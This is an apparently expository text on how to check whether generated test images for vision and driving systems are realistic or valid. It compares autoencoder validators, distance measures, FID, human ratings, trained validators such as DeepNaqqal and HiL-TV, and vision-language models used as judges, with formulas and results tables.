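| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

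Some of the difference may come from the measure of change, which may behave differently on tiny pictures, rather than from the viewers. But raters who can't tell what a small picture shows can hardly judge whether a camera took it.

Subtle lighting errors are easy to miss at any size. A person 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow 2.9 metres long when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, and 2.4 metres long when it is at 35 degrees. A viewer would have to compare a pasted pedestrian's shadow with others in the scene to notice that its length was wrong. The raters in the Scooter experiments spent only six to eight seconds on each image.

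With rare scenes, people tend to make the opposite mistake and reject images that are possible, like the pedestrian on the unlikely road. It helps to ask raters separately whether the picture looks like a photograph and whether the scene could happen. The study should also include real photographs of the rare condition. If raters reject real pictures of a road through cracked glass as often as generated ones, their rejections are not evidence that the generated ones are unrealistic.

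Human judgement is weakest for sensors whose data is unlike what people see. Software displays LiDAR data as dots on a screen, often from an angle other than the sensor's. People may recognise a cluster of dots as a pedestrian, but twelve rows of dots look much like sixteen. Only a calculation from the distance and the beam spacing can show how many rows the sensor could have recorded.

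## Comparing a test image with real data

Human judges take seconds per image and have to be paid, so they are impractical for a search that tries thousands of images. Most automatic checks instead compare a generated image with a collection of real ones and flag it as suspect if it is too far from them. The collection is usually the training data of the system under test, because the developers already have it.

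The hard part is choosing a measure of distance. Comparing pixels directly does not work, because two photographs of the same picket fence taken from positions a few centimetres apart can differ at almost every pixel. Researchers instead measure how well a neural network can rebuild the image, or how much the image's features differ from those of real images. Features are numbers that a network calculates from an image before producing its answer.

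### Rebuilding the image from a short description

A variational autoencoder can validate images as well as generate them. It compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network relies on regularities in its training images, such as a grey road between green verges. If those images show only sunny drives, the network should rebuild another sunny road accurately and a snowy one badly.

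Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, score an image $x$ by its average squared difference from the reconstruction $x'$:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc})^2$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the width and height in pixels and $C$ is the number of colour channels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error is 0.01 when every rebuilt pixel is off by 0.1 and 0.04 when every one is off by 0.2.

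An average over the whole picture can hide a local fault. Suppose an editor pastes a pedestrian into a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels but leaves out her shadow, which should have covered 1,200 pixels. Even if the autoencoder's reconstruction included the shadow, and so differed from the image by 0.3 at each of those pixels, the mean squared error would rise by only about 0.0001.

### Choosing a threshold

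A validator needs a score threshold to accept or reject images. DAIV and SelfOracle, two validators that testers often use, set this threshold in different ways.

DAIV, short for Distribution-Aware Input Validation, is Riccio and Tonella's name for the method that Dola and colleagues used to separate valid from invalid test images. Its autoencoder gives each rebuilt pixel a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single value. The score is the probability of the original image under those distributions. With a normal distribution, a pixel of value $x$ contributes

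$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \sigma$$

to the logarithm of that probability, apart from a constant. A background pixel of 0.05 where the network expects 0 counts for little if the spread is 0.1. If the spread is 0.01, the pixel is five standard deviations out. This may be one reason why DAIV rejected so many digits with faint noise on their black backgrounds.

To set the threshold, Dola and colleagues add a second dataset of images that are certainly invalid for the task. For handwritten digits they use pictures of clothing, and for house numbers the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then try a range of thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure,

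$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$, the precision, is the share of rejected images that really come from the invalid set, and $R$, the recall, is the share of the invalid set that the validator rejects. For house numbers, the best threshold wrongly accepts 6.19% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and wrongly rejects 2.4% of the real house numbers. Precision and recall are then both about 94%, and so is $F$. For handwritten digits, $F$ is 0.99.

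Those scores measure how well DAIV tells digits from clothing. A test generator produces distorted digits, and the threshold may be in the wrong place for them. Dola and colleagues repeated their experiment with PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes the probability of an image directly. It also reached an $F$ of 0.99 on digits and clothing. But when DLFuzz added faint noise to digit images to fool one of their four classifiers, the autoencoder rejected less than 1% of the resulting images and PixelCNN++ rejected all of them.

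Generative models can also assign a higher probability to images unlike their training data than to the training data itself. For example, an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images. Dola and colleagues chose handwritten digits and house numbers partly because models trained on them don't have this problem, so their results provide little evidence about datasets where it occurs.

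SelfOracle does not need an invalid set. Stocco and colleagues calculate the reconstruction error of every training image and fit a gamma distribution to the results. This is a curve that starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, the share of familiar images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the threshold is

$$\theta = F_\Gamma^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

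where $F_\Gamma(e)$ is the probability that the fitted curve gives to errors up to $e$. Suppose the mean training error is 0.010 and the curve's shape parameter is 4. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.025, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at 0.040. With the lower rate, an image passes until its error is four times the average.

A rate of 0.01% is only six of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, so the threshold depends heavily on how well the curve fits the most extreme errors. The rate also does not measure how many bad images will pass.

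### A warning system used as a filter

Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle to run inside a car and warn of trouble a few seconds ahead, not to filter test images. They tested it in a simulator with three steering models, in the sunny conditions the models were trained on and then in darkness, rain, snow and fog. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in the sunny conditions.

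Testers who use SelfOracle as a validator discard an image when it raises the same alarm that would warn a driver to take over. Those warnings were useful in the car because unfamiliar weather often preceded a failure, so a filter that discards images of unfamiliar weather will also discard some of those failures.

However, unfamiliar conditions often did not lead to failure. For one steering model, at a looser threshold, the variational autoencoder gave a warning before 149 of 196 failures, but it also raised 304 alarms in unfamiliar conditions where no failure followed.

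### Checking the validators against people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement. They ran five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative networks, and DeepJanus edits outlines. Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a classifier got wrong, all starting from a 5. Every generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified ImageNet pictures, starting from a pizza.

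The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two of them looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or said the image showed none. For ImageNet, they could choose pizza, the classifier's wrong answer, another real object or no real object. Each survey included one obvious image as an attention check. The researchers dropped an image if one assessor found it valid and the other didn't, which removed 166 of the 1,080 images.

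The table gives the percentage of images that each validator accepted and the percentage that people found valid. The last column gives the share of the images people found valid that still showed the original digit or a pizza. DAIV used the invalid sets described above, plus photographs of celebrities' faces for ImageNet. SelfOracle used a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

| Images | Generator | DAIV | SelfOracle | People | Label kept |
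|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 |
| | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 |
| | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 |
| | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 |
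| | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table's figure of 85% for SelfOracle on DLFuzz's digits is doubtful, because the paper's detailed counts show that SelfOracle accepted all 99 of the digits on which the assessors agreed.

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but the 78% is less impressive than it sounds. People found most of the images valid, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often. Adding up the paper's counts over all the generators and datasets gives this comparison:

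| Validator | Valid, accepted | Valid, wrongly rejected | Invalid, wrongly accepted | Invalid, rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 603 | 216 | 55 | 40 | 70% |
| SelfOracle | 712 | 107 | 66 | 29 | 81% |
| Accepting everything | 819 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 90% |

About 90% of the images were valid before filtering. Filtering with either validator raised this only to about 92% and discarded 107 or 216 usable tests, depending on the validator. Most of the correct rejections came from DeepJanus's house numbers, but both validators rejected almost all of those, whether or not people could read them. Among the other images, DAIV rejected 10 of the 65 invalid ones and SelfOracle rejected none.

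The validators did worst on the handwritten digits. DAIV rejected 138 images and SelfOracle rejected 60, all of which people had judged valid. Both validators accepted all 19 images that people had judged invalid. DeepXplore generated 18 of those 19, and its brightness change turns some digits almost completely black or white. Nearly black images may be easy to reconstruct because most of every MNIST image is black, but the study did not test this explanation.

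All of these images had caused a classifier to err, so the validators' error rates on them apply to reported failures. The earlier illustration had 180 real failures and 400 false ones, so 69% of the reports were false. A validator with DAIV's or SelfOracle's error rates would reduce that share to 64%. This is only a rough guide, because the illustration concerned unrealistic images rather than invalid ones.

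The study covers few kinds of image: every digit started as a 5 and every ImageNet picture as a pizza, so other classes might give different results. The counts also leave out images the assessors disagreed on, including 134 house numbers, which are probably also the hardest for a validator to judge.

### Incoherent pizzas and legible house numbers

Both validators accepted all 20 of SINVAD's ImageNet images. Human assessors agreed on only ten of them, judging six (60%) valid and four invalid. With so few images, the true share of valid ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but the four rejected images still show that a validator can accept images people judge invalid.

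Riccio and Tonella explain that ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns to rebuild edges, textures and patches of colour of almost every kind. It can then rebuild a picture made of those pieces even if they don't form an object. DAIV's invalid set didn't help, because it consisted of photographs of faces, which contain many of the same small features. The scores of the faces and the ImageNet pictures overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well.

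DAIV and SelfOracle made the opposite error on DeepJanus's black-and-white outlines of house numbers, rejecting images that people found valid. People found 61% of the outlines valid, but DAIV rejected all 100 and SelfOracle rejected 99. The one image that SelfOracle accepted was one that people found invalid.

Rejecting these outlines is a mistake if the validators are meant to check whether people can read the number. It is easier to defend if they are meant to check whether a colour camera could have taken the picture, since such a camera is unlikely to turn a painted house number into a bare black-and-white outline. But the validators rejected the outlines for being unlike the training photographs, and they might reject a genuine photograph for the same reason. For example, if a car's camera switches to infrared at night and the training data contain only daytime drives, real night images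 will be just as unlike the training data.

Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label. On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. SINVAD's images were the most misleading. Both validators accepted all 100, and people judged 90% valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A 1 resembles the autoencoder's training data as much as a 5 does, so a better threshold would not have helped.

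Researchers still rely on the study's agreement figure. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses SelfOracle to check its test images and cites the tool's high agreement with people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines reconstruction error with several other measures and uses labels that people give to selected images during training. It reports significantly better results than with reconstruction error alone. Riccio and Tonella themselves suggest training validators on slightly noisy images and giving them some information about what the images mean.

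### Drawing a sphere around the training data

An autoencoder learns to rebuild images, and using one as a validator assumes that it will rebuild strange images badly. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) contrasts this with deep support vector data description (DeepSVDD), which trains a network specifically to detect anomalies.

As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method, the developer first trains an autoencoder on normal images and averages their compressed versions to get a centre, $c$. The developer then discards the half that rebuilds images and trains the other half, $\phi$, to place every normal image as close to $c$ as possible:

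$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \lVert W^l \rVert^2$$

$W$ stands for the network's weights, $W^l$ for those in layer $l$, and the second term discourages large weights. A new image's score is its squared distance from $c$. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) reviews another version, which also learns a radius $R$ and classifies an image as an anomaly if it falls outside the sphere.

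The network could get a perfect training score by sending every image to the centre, but it would then detect nothing. To make this harder, developers leave out the constant terms that a network normally adds in each layer and avoid functions whose output levels off.

An image can still get a good score without resembling any training image. Suppose the network uses two features and places city streets around the point (−1, 0) and motorways around (1, 0). The centre is then at (0, 0), and a sphere of radius 1.2 encloses both groups. A garbled image that lands at (0, 0) gets the best possible score, although no training image is near that point. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a DeepSVDD sphere with such a large empty space, and explains that training pulls the data towards the centre without making them fill the sphere evenly.

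### Measuring distance in units of spread

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely each feature normally varies, and how the features vary together. If $\mu$ is the average of the training features $z$ and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of their variances and covariances, the squared distance is

$$MD(z) = (z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

With one feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. For a classifier, the tester calculates a distance to each class and takes the smallest.

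*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that this works well for images very unlike the training data, such as house numbers given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It often fails for images close to the training data, which is where many edited test images would be. The proposed fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. In the notation of *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022),

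$$RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) - MD_0(z)$$

where $MD_k$ is the distance to class $k$ and $MD_0$ the distance to all the training data together, ignoring class.

Suppose a classifier of road users has two features. The first averages 0 for pedestrians and 10 for cars, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second is overall brightness, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3 in both classes. One test image shows an ordinary pedestrian, with a first feature of 0 but a brightness of 9. Another has a brightness of 0 but a first feature of 3, which fits neither class. Both images have a plain squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the pedestrian class.

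If the classes are equally common, the first feature has a mean of 5 and a variance of 26 over the whole dataset. The bright pedestrian's distance to the whole dataset is about 10, so its relative distance is −1. The image that fits neither class has a distance to the whole dataset of only 0.15, so its relative distance is almost 9. The relative distance is therefore high for the strange object but not for the strange brightness.

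Ignoring the brightness suits a classifier looking for unknown objects, but someone checking for realism may want to know about it. A generator could leave the same unnatural brightness or texture in pictures of every class, and subtracting the distance to the whole dataset could hide this flaw.

Both distances are also hard to estimate. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the relative version relies on statistical assumptions that often fail on varied data, and that it works less well with many features. With 2,048 features, $\Sigma$ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand photographs.

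### Scoring a whole set with Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares one set of images with another. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to measure how well generative networks imitate real images. It passes both sets through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and fits a many-dimensional normal distribution to each set of features. If the real features have mean $m_r$ and covariance $C_r$, and the generated ones $m_g$ and $C_g$, then

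$$FID = \lVert m_r - m_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$FID = (m_r - m_g)^2 + (s_r - s_g)^2$$

where $s_r$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and 0 means that the means and spreads match exactly.

Dola lists FID's inability to separate a lack of variety from other faults as one of the metric's known shortcomings. For example, a feature might have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs of snow. If one generator's images have a mean of 11.5 and the same standard deviation, their FID is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. Images from a second generator, with the right mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5, have the same FID. Yet the first generator makes all its snow slightly wrong, while the second makes almost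 the same snow every time.

She describes two measures, Density and Coverage, that separate them better. Both use a small region around each real image that extends to its nearest real neighbours. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their region, and Density is the rate at which generated images fall into those regions. The generator with too little variety would have high Density and low Coverage.

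FID doesn't measure whether a particular image is realistic. Suppose a synthetic set contains 98 images whose feature is exactly 10, one at 24.1 and one at −4.1. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 2. If the real images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is almost 0, although two of the synthetic images are seven standard deviations from the mean. If the vision system fails on those two, the low FID doesn't show that the failures are real.

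Less contrived sets have the same problem. If 99% of the images match the real distribution and the other 1% have a value of 18, the FID is about 0.03. Shifting every image by 0.5, a quarter of a standard deviation, gives an FID of 0.25. The harmless shift therefore scores about nine times worse than the set with a few badly wrong images, which a search for failures is likely to pick out.

### Do the scores follow human judgement?

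In *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026), Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues tested several scores on computer-rendered pictures of virology plates, dishes where a virus has left holes in a layer of stained cells. They reproduced one real photograph at three levels of realism and compared each version with the original.

| Realism of the rendering | Mean squared pixel error | SSIM | LPIPS | Gradient difference | FID |
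|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.0102 | 0.7808 | 0.339 | 0.046 | 122.80 |
| Medium | 0.0101 | 0.7973 | 0.343 | 0.266 | 148.53 |
| Low | 0.0295 | 0.7728 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 166.65 |

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, LPIPS compares the features a network extracts from them, and the gradient difference compares how sharply brightness changes across them. SSIM is higher for similar images, and the other scores are lower. LPIPS, the gradient difference and FID rank the renderings in the expected order, but pixel error and SSIM rank the medium version slightly ahead of the high one.

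This is weak evidence that FID follows perceived realism. The researchers made the three versions themselves, from a single scene. They also calculated FID from single pictures by cutting each one into six patches, far too few to estimate the spread of Inception's features.

They then trained models on larger rendered sets and tested them on real photographs. The most realistic large set had a better FID than the medium one, 103 against 146, and gave much better results on the wells, the large round compartments of the plate. On the tiny holes left by the virus, the medium set did slightly better, with an average precision of 0.26 against 0.23. Its gradients were also closer to those of the real photographs. This experiment concerned training images, but it suggests that one score for a whole picture may not reflect the details a particular task depends on.

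In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) used satellite images and a larger group of people. They recruited 95 participants and kept the 88 who passed the attention checks. In one task, participants saw an image and an altered version and said whether both showed the same scene. The table lists their accuracy alongside the FID between real Turkish training images and real Turkish test images altered in the same way.

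| Change | People's accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 2.09 |
| Flip | 91.8% | 2.33 |
| Rotation | 94.1% | 36.51 |
| Noise | 79.2% | 54.98 |
| All changes combined | 56.6% | 89.86 |

Rotation raised FID more than seventeenfold but barely affected recognition. A satellite image has no natural top or bottom, but Çağlar and Temizel suggest that Inception's features are sensitive to direction because the network learned from ordinary photographs. Rotating a square picture can also leave blank corners, which could account for some of the rise. Recognition also doesn't measure realism, since people might recognise the scene in a rotated image and still notice that someone had altered it.

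In another task, participants rated single images for realism from 1 to 5. One synthetic set, made with the generative network StyleGAN3, averaged 3.43. Real images averaged 3.54 for Turkey, 3.42 for South Korea, 3.32 for Europe and 3.09 for California and Nevada. A tester would need these scores for real images to know that 3.43 is about as high as real photographs score.

Çağlar and Temizel see a stark misalignment between FID and human perception. Part of it comes from comparing FID scores that use different reference sets. If the Turkish training images are the reference throughout, FID and human ratings are moderately related across the eight sets that have both, with a rank correlation of about 0.55. The real South Korean images weaken this relationship most. Their FID was 54, worse than four of the five synthetic sets, but people rated them almost as highly as the real Turkish images.

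The number of images in each set also affects FID. Real images from Turkey scored 2.09 against other real images from Turkey, while real European images scored 0.36 against other real European images. Çağlar and Temizel attribute this difference to the European dataset being about eleven times larger. A tester should therefore compare sets of the same size against the same reference images and include a set of real images as a baseline.

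### Why similarity does not establish physical realisability

The South Korean images show that a real image doesn't have to resemble the reference data. A satellite took all of them, yet they were further from the Turkish photographs than most of the synthetic images. A view through cracked glass, or of a white truck against a bright sky, may also be far from a car's training data and still be what its camera would record.

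An image or a sequence can closely resemble real data and still be physically impossible. For example, two frames from the training data might show a car 40 metres ahead and a car 10 metres ahead. Both are real photographs, but if a sequence uses them to show the same car a tenth of a second apart, the gap closes at 300 metres per second. Similarly, a pedestrian pasted into an image can be twice the right height for her position even if all the pixels resemble the training data.

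Distance from the training data is still useful for claims about training. But a large distance shows only that the image is unfamiliar. Developers have to find out separately whether the cause is an unusual scene or a defect in the generator.

A tester can get a more relevant answer by comparing a generated snow image with a reference set of real snow photographs from the same camera. This avoids penalising the image for not looking like a sunny road. Such photographs are scarce, which is why testers generate snow images. A small set may still reveal that a generator gives snow the wrong texture, but it won't show whether the pedestrian in any one image is the right size or in a possible place.

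## Trained classifiers and vision-language models as judges of realism

DAIV, SelfOracle and similar validators are not trained on human judgments of generated images, so they can reject an image only for being unlike their training data. One alternative is to train a network on images that people have already accepted or rejected. Another is to use a vision-language model, which has learned what things such as snow look like from huge numbers of captioned pictures and needs no labelled examples.

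### Learning from people's verdicts

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues took the first approach in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026). They reused the images of digits and house numbers from Riccio and Tonella's study, all of which had fooled a classifier, and people's judgments of whether each image was valid. That study had only 80 ImageNet images, too few to train on, so they generated a set of 480 and recruited 96 people to judge them in the same way.

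Their validator, DeepNaqqal, is built on VGG16, a network already trained to classify objects in photographs. The researchers replaced its classification layers with new ones that label an image "valid" or "invalid", and trained only those layers. This fine-tuning needs far fewer labelled images than training a network from scratch. They used 70% of the images for training and the rest for testing.

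People had rejected only 19 of the handwritten digits as invalid, so a network could score well by always answering "valid". The researchers therefore grouped the training images by generator and verdict, and added slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies to the small groups. They kept a copy only if the classifier under test still got it wrong, because the validator is meant to sort images that cause errors. Each copy keeps its original's verdict without anyone checking it, and the copies add little variety.

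The table shows how often each validator agreed with people on the test images. The last row is calculated from the counts in Riccio and Tonella's study.

| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
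| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepting everything | about 96% | about 81% | not known |

DeepNaqqal did best on all three tasks. On digits and house numbers, it was also the only validator more accurate than accepting every image, by about 2 and 5 percentage points respectively. On ImageNet, its margin over accepting everything is probably about 1 point, since DAIV accepted every ImageNet picture in the earlier study and may have done so again. For 1,000 house numbers, accepting everything would give about 190 wrong verdicts, and DeepNaqqal would give about 140. The paper's text says DeepNaqqal led the next best validator on house numbers by 0.8%, but its results show a lead of 6.7 points.

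DeepNaqqal's score depended heavily on which network it used. With a smaller network in place of vgg16, it scored only 76.9% on house numbers, lower than it would have scored by accepting every image.

### New generators and fewer labels

Testers will often want to validate the output of a generator whose images nobody has labelled. To imitate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all the generators except one and tested it on the one left out. Averaged over the generators, it agreed with people on 96.0% of digits, 81.9% of house numbers and 92.9% of ImageNet pictures. They describe it as the most stable validator in this test, but a validator that accepted every image would score almost exactly the same on digits and house numbers. On ImageNet, DAIV did slightly better, with 93.9%.

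The averages combine gains and losses. On DeepJanus's outlines of house numbers, DeepNaqqal scored 73.7%, above the 61% for accepting every image. On DLFuzz's noisy house numbers, it scored 84.9%, below the 96% for accepting every image.

Labelled images from the generator in use helped much more. When the researchers trained and tested DeepNaqqal on images from the same generator, it reached 94.4% on DeepJanus's house numbers. On DeepXplore's digits it reached 98.0%, compared with 84.3% when trained only on images from other generators. A team that adopts a new generator would therefore benefit from labelling some of its images first.

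When they trained with only a tenth of the labelled images, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on digits, 3.3 on house numbers and 2.8 on ImageNet. For house numbers, that tenth is only about 26 images. The falls are small partly because accuracy had little room to drop. At 82.6%, the house-number validator is again barely better than accepting everything.

DeepNaqqal imitates people's answers about what a picture shows. It therefore judges validity, not whether a camera could have taken the image. For example, it would probably accept an image of a 5 that has been changed into a clear 1.

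### Sending the doubtful images to a person

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* describes HiL-TV, a validator that divides the work between a classifier and a person. The researchers developed it with SmartInside AI, a company that makes software for detecting defects in power equipment, such as cracked insulators. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to test its software in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow, each at three strengths, to 847 of the photographs.

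HiL-TV compares each edited photograph with its original using 13 measures, including SSIM, VIF and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It passes the results to a small classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A person first labels a share of the pairs, say a tenth. The classifier learns from these and predicts a verdict for every remaining pair, and the program accepts the predictions whose confidence is above a chosen threshold, say 95%. The program then picks a random batch of the pairs that are left for the person to label, retrains the classifier on everything labelled so far, and repeats the process until no pairs remain.

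Two trained labellers looked for distortion, missing equipment and objects the editor had wrongly added. The company's experts then checked that the edit had not changed whether an insulator was cracked. HiL-TV is therefore trained partly on judgements of whether the label was still correct after the edit, unlike DeepNaqqal. Of the 6,493 pairs in the final dataset, 54% were valid.

The researchers also used 1,574 pairs of tiny CIFAR-10 images from Hu and colleagues' study. The last column below is calculated from the other two figures in each row.

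| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Pairs labelled by a person | Errors among the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 96% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Power equipment | 99% | 43.0% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 5.6% |

For the power equipment, the first setting would spare a person about 5,200 of the 6,493 judgements but give about 260 wrong verdicts. The second would spare about 3,700 and give about 65 wrong verdicts. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024), a master's thesis on the same tool, reports an intermediate result of 98% accuracy when people label about 40% of the pairs, or 70% of them for CIFAR-10. The company was willing to label at most 40% of the pairs for 96% accuracy and 60% for 99%. The CIFAR-10 results meet neither limit.

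The researchers simulated the person by looking up the known verdict, so the overall accuracy counts every label from the person as correct. On CIFAR-10, most of the 99% therefore comes from those labels rather than from the classifier. Real labellers make mistakes. The two in this study disagreed on about 13% of the pairs, and the researchers removed those pairs from the dataset.

A person also never sees the classifier's high-confidence mistakes, which then become training data for the next round. If a new version of the editor started to erase small cracks without changing the 13 measures much, HiL-TV could accept the images with high confidence. A tester could guard against this by also sending a person a random sample of the confident verdicts.

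### Asking vision-language models

Vision-language models did poorly on the digits in the DeepNaqqal study. People judged all of DLFuzz's noisy digits valid, but GPT-5.1 agreed on only 26.3% of them. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the models worse, because they repeated the examples' labels whatever the new image showed. Maryam and colleagues suggest that such models' training data included few images of this kind.

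Street scenes in bad weather are probably more familiar to them. Ruck and colleagues edited each of 40 clear-day photographs from a car-mounted camera to show fog, rain, snow and night. They used two libraries of fixed rules, imgaug and albumentations, which add noise or change brightness and contrast. They also used four generative editors that follow written instructions: GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs.

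GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges. Each model received the original and the edited photograph together. It had to explain its reasoning, then answer yes only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

Averaged over judges and conditions, the acceptance rates for the generative editors were 94.8% for Qwen, 90.2% for Gemini, 85.8% for GPT-Image-1 and 62.6% for Flux. Qwen's rate was about 3.6 times that of imgaug, the better of the two rule-based libraries, at 26.3%. The libraries came closest to the generative editors on fog, with rates just over 60% for each. They did much worse on snow, where the judges accepted only 3.3% of albumentations' images. Flux's rate was only 17.6% for night images, because it often made the scene almost black.

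The judges also assessed 40 genuine photographs of each condition:

| Condition | Genuine photographs | Qwen | Gemini | GPT-Image-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 84.0% |

Ruck and colleagues treat the pass rate of genuine photographs as a practical ceiling, which Qwen reaches for rain and slightly exceeds for snow. But the judges saw each genuine photograph alone and judged only its weather, while the edited images also had to pass a comparison with the original. On the other hand, the edited images may show heavier weather than the genuine ones, some of which could have been taken in drizzle or just after a shower. Equal rates therefore don't show that Qwen's rain is as realistic as real rain.

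The researchers had three language models classify the judges' explanations for rejecting images. Overall, 80% of the classifications were for unrealistic appearance alone. For the best editors, though, most were for a change to the contents of the scene alone (67% for Qwen and 74% for GPT-Image-1). In one case, Qwen added convincing fog but removed a black car and a white van. A detector that correctly reported no van in that image would fail the test if the original labels were still used.

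### Where the judges and the distance disagree

Ruck and colleagues also measured how far each edited image was from real photographs of the same weather. They used relative Mahalanobis distance on features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Like the judges, this measure ranked all four generative editors above both rule-based libraries. But it ranked GPT-Image-1 first, while the judges ranked it third.

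To see which was more reliable, the researchers looked at the images on which the judges and the distance measure disagreed most. All three judges rejected some rule-based "rain" images that had a blue tint but no falling rain or wet surfaces. One of these images had a distance score of −2.4, which put it closer to the reference set of real rain photographs than other real rain photographs were on average (0.2), probably because the tint resembles an overcast day.

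The results for night images were similar. Flux's almost black scenes had distances of 92 to 142, compared with 337 to 406 for night scenes from Gemini and Qwen, which had visible streetlights and headlights. The judges unanimously accepted the Gemini and Qwen scenes and rejected Flux's. Their verdicts are more useful to a tester here, because a black image tests very little.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked extreme cases and compared them by eye, without independent assessors. They may also have estimated the distance badly, because CLIP has 768 features and they had only about 800 reference photographs per condition, assuming the four conditions were about equally common.

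### How much depends on the choice of judge

Of the three judges, Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited images, GPT-4o 72.2% and Gemini 43.8%. Yet Gemini also accepted the most genuine photographs (99.4%). It may have detected flaws in the edited images that the other two missed, but confirming this would require human verdicts on the same images.

All three judges ranked the generative editors in the same order, but the gap in acceptance rates depended on the judge. Qwen's acceptance rate was 65 times that of imgaug with Gemini alone and 2.6 times with the other two judges. The ratio of 3.6 averages across these different standards, so it is less reliable than the ranking.

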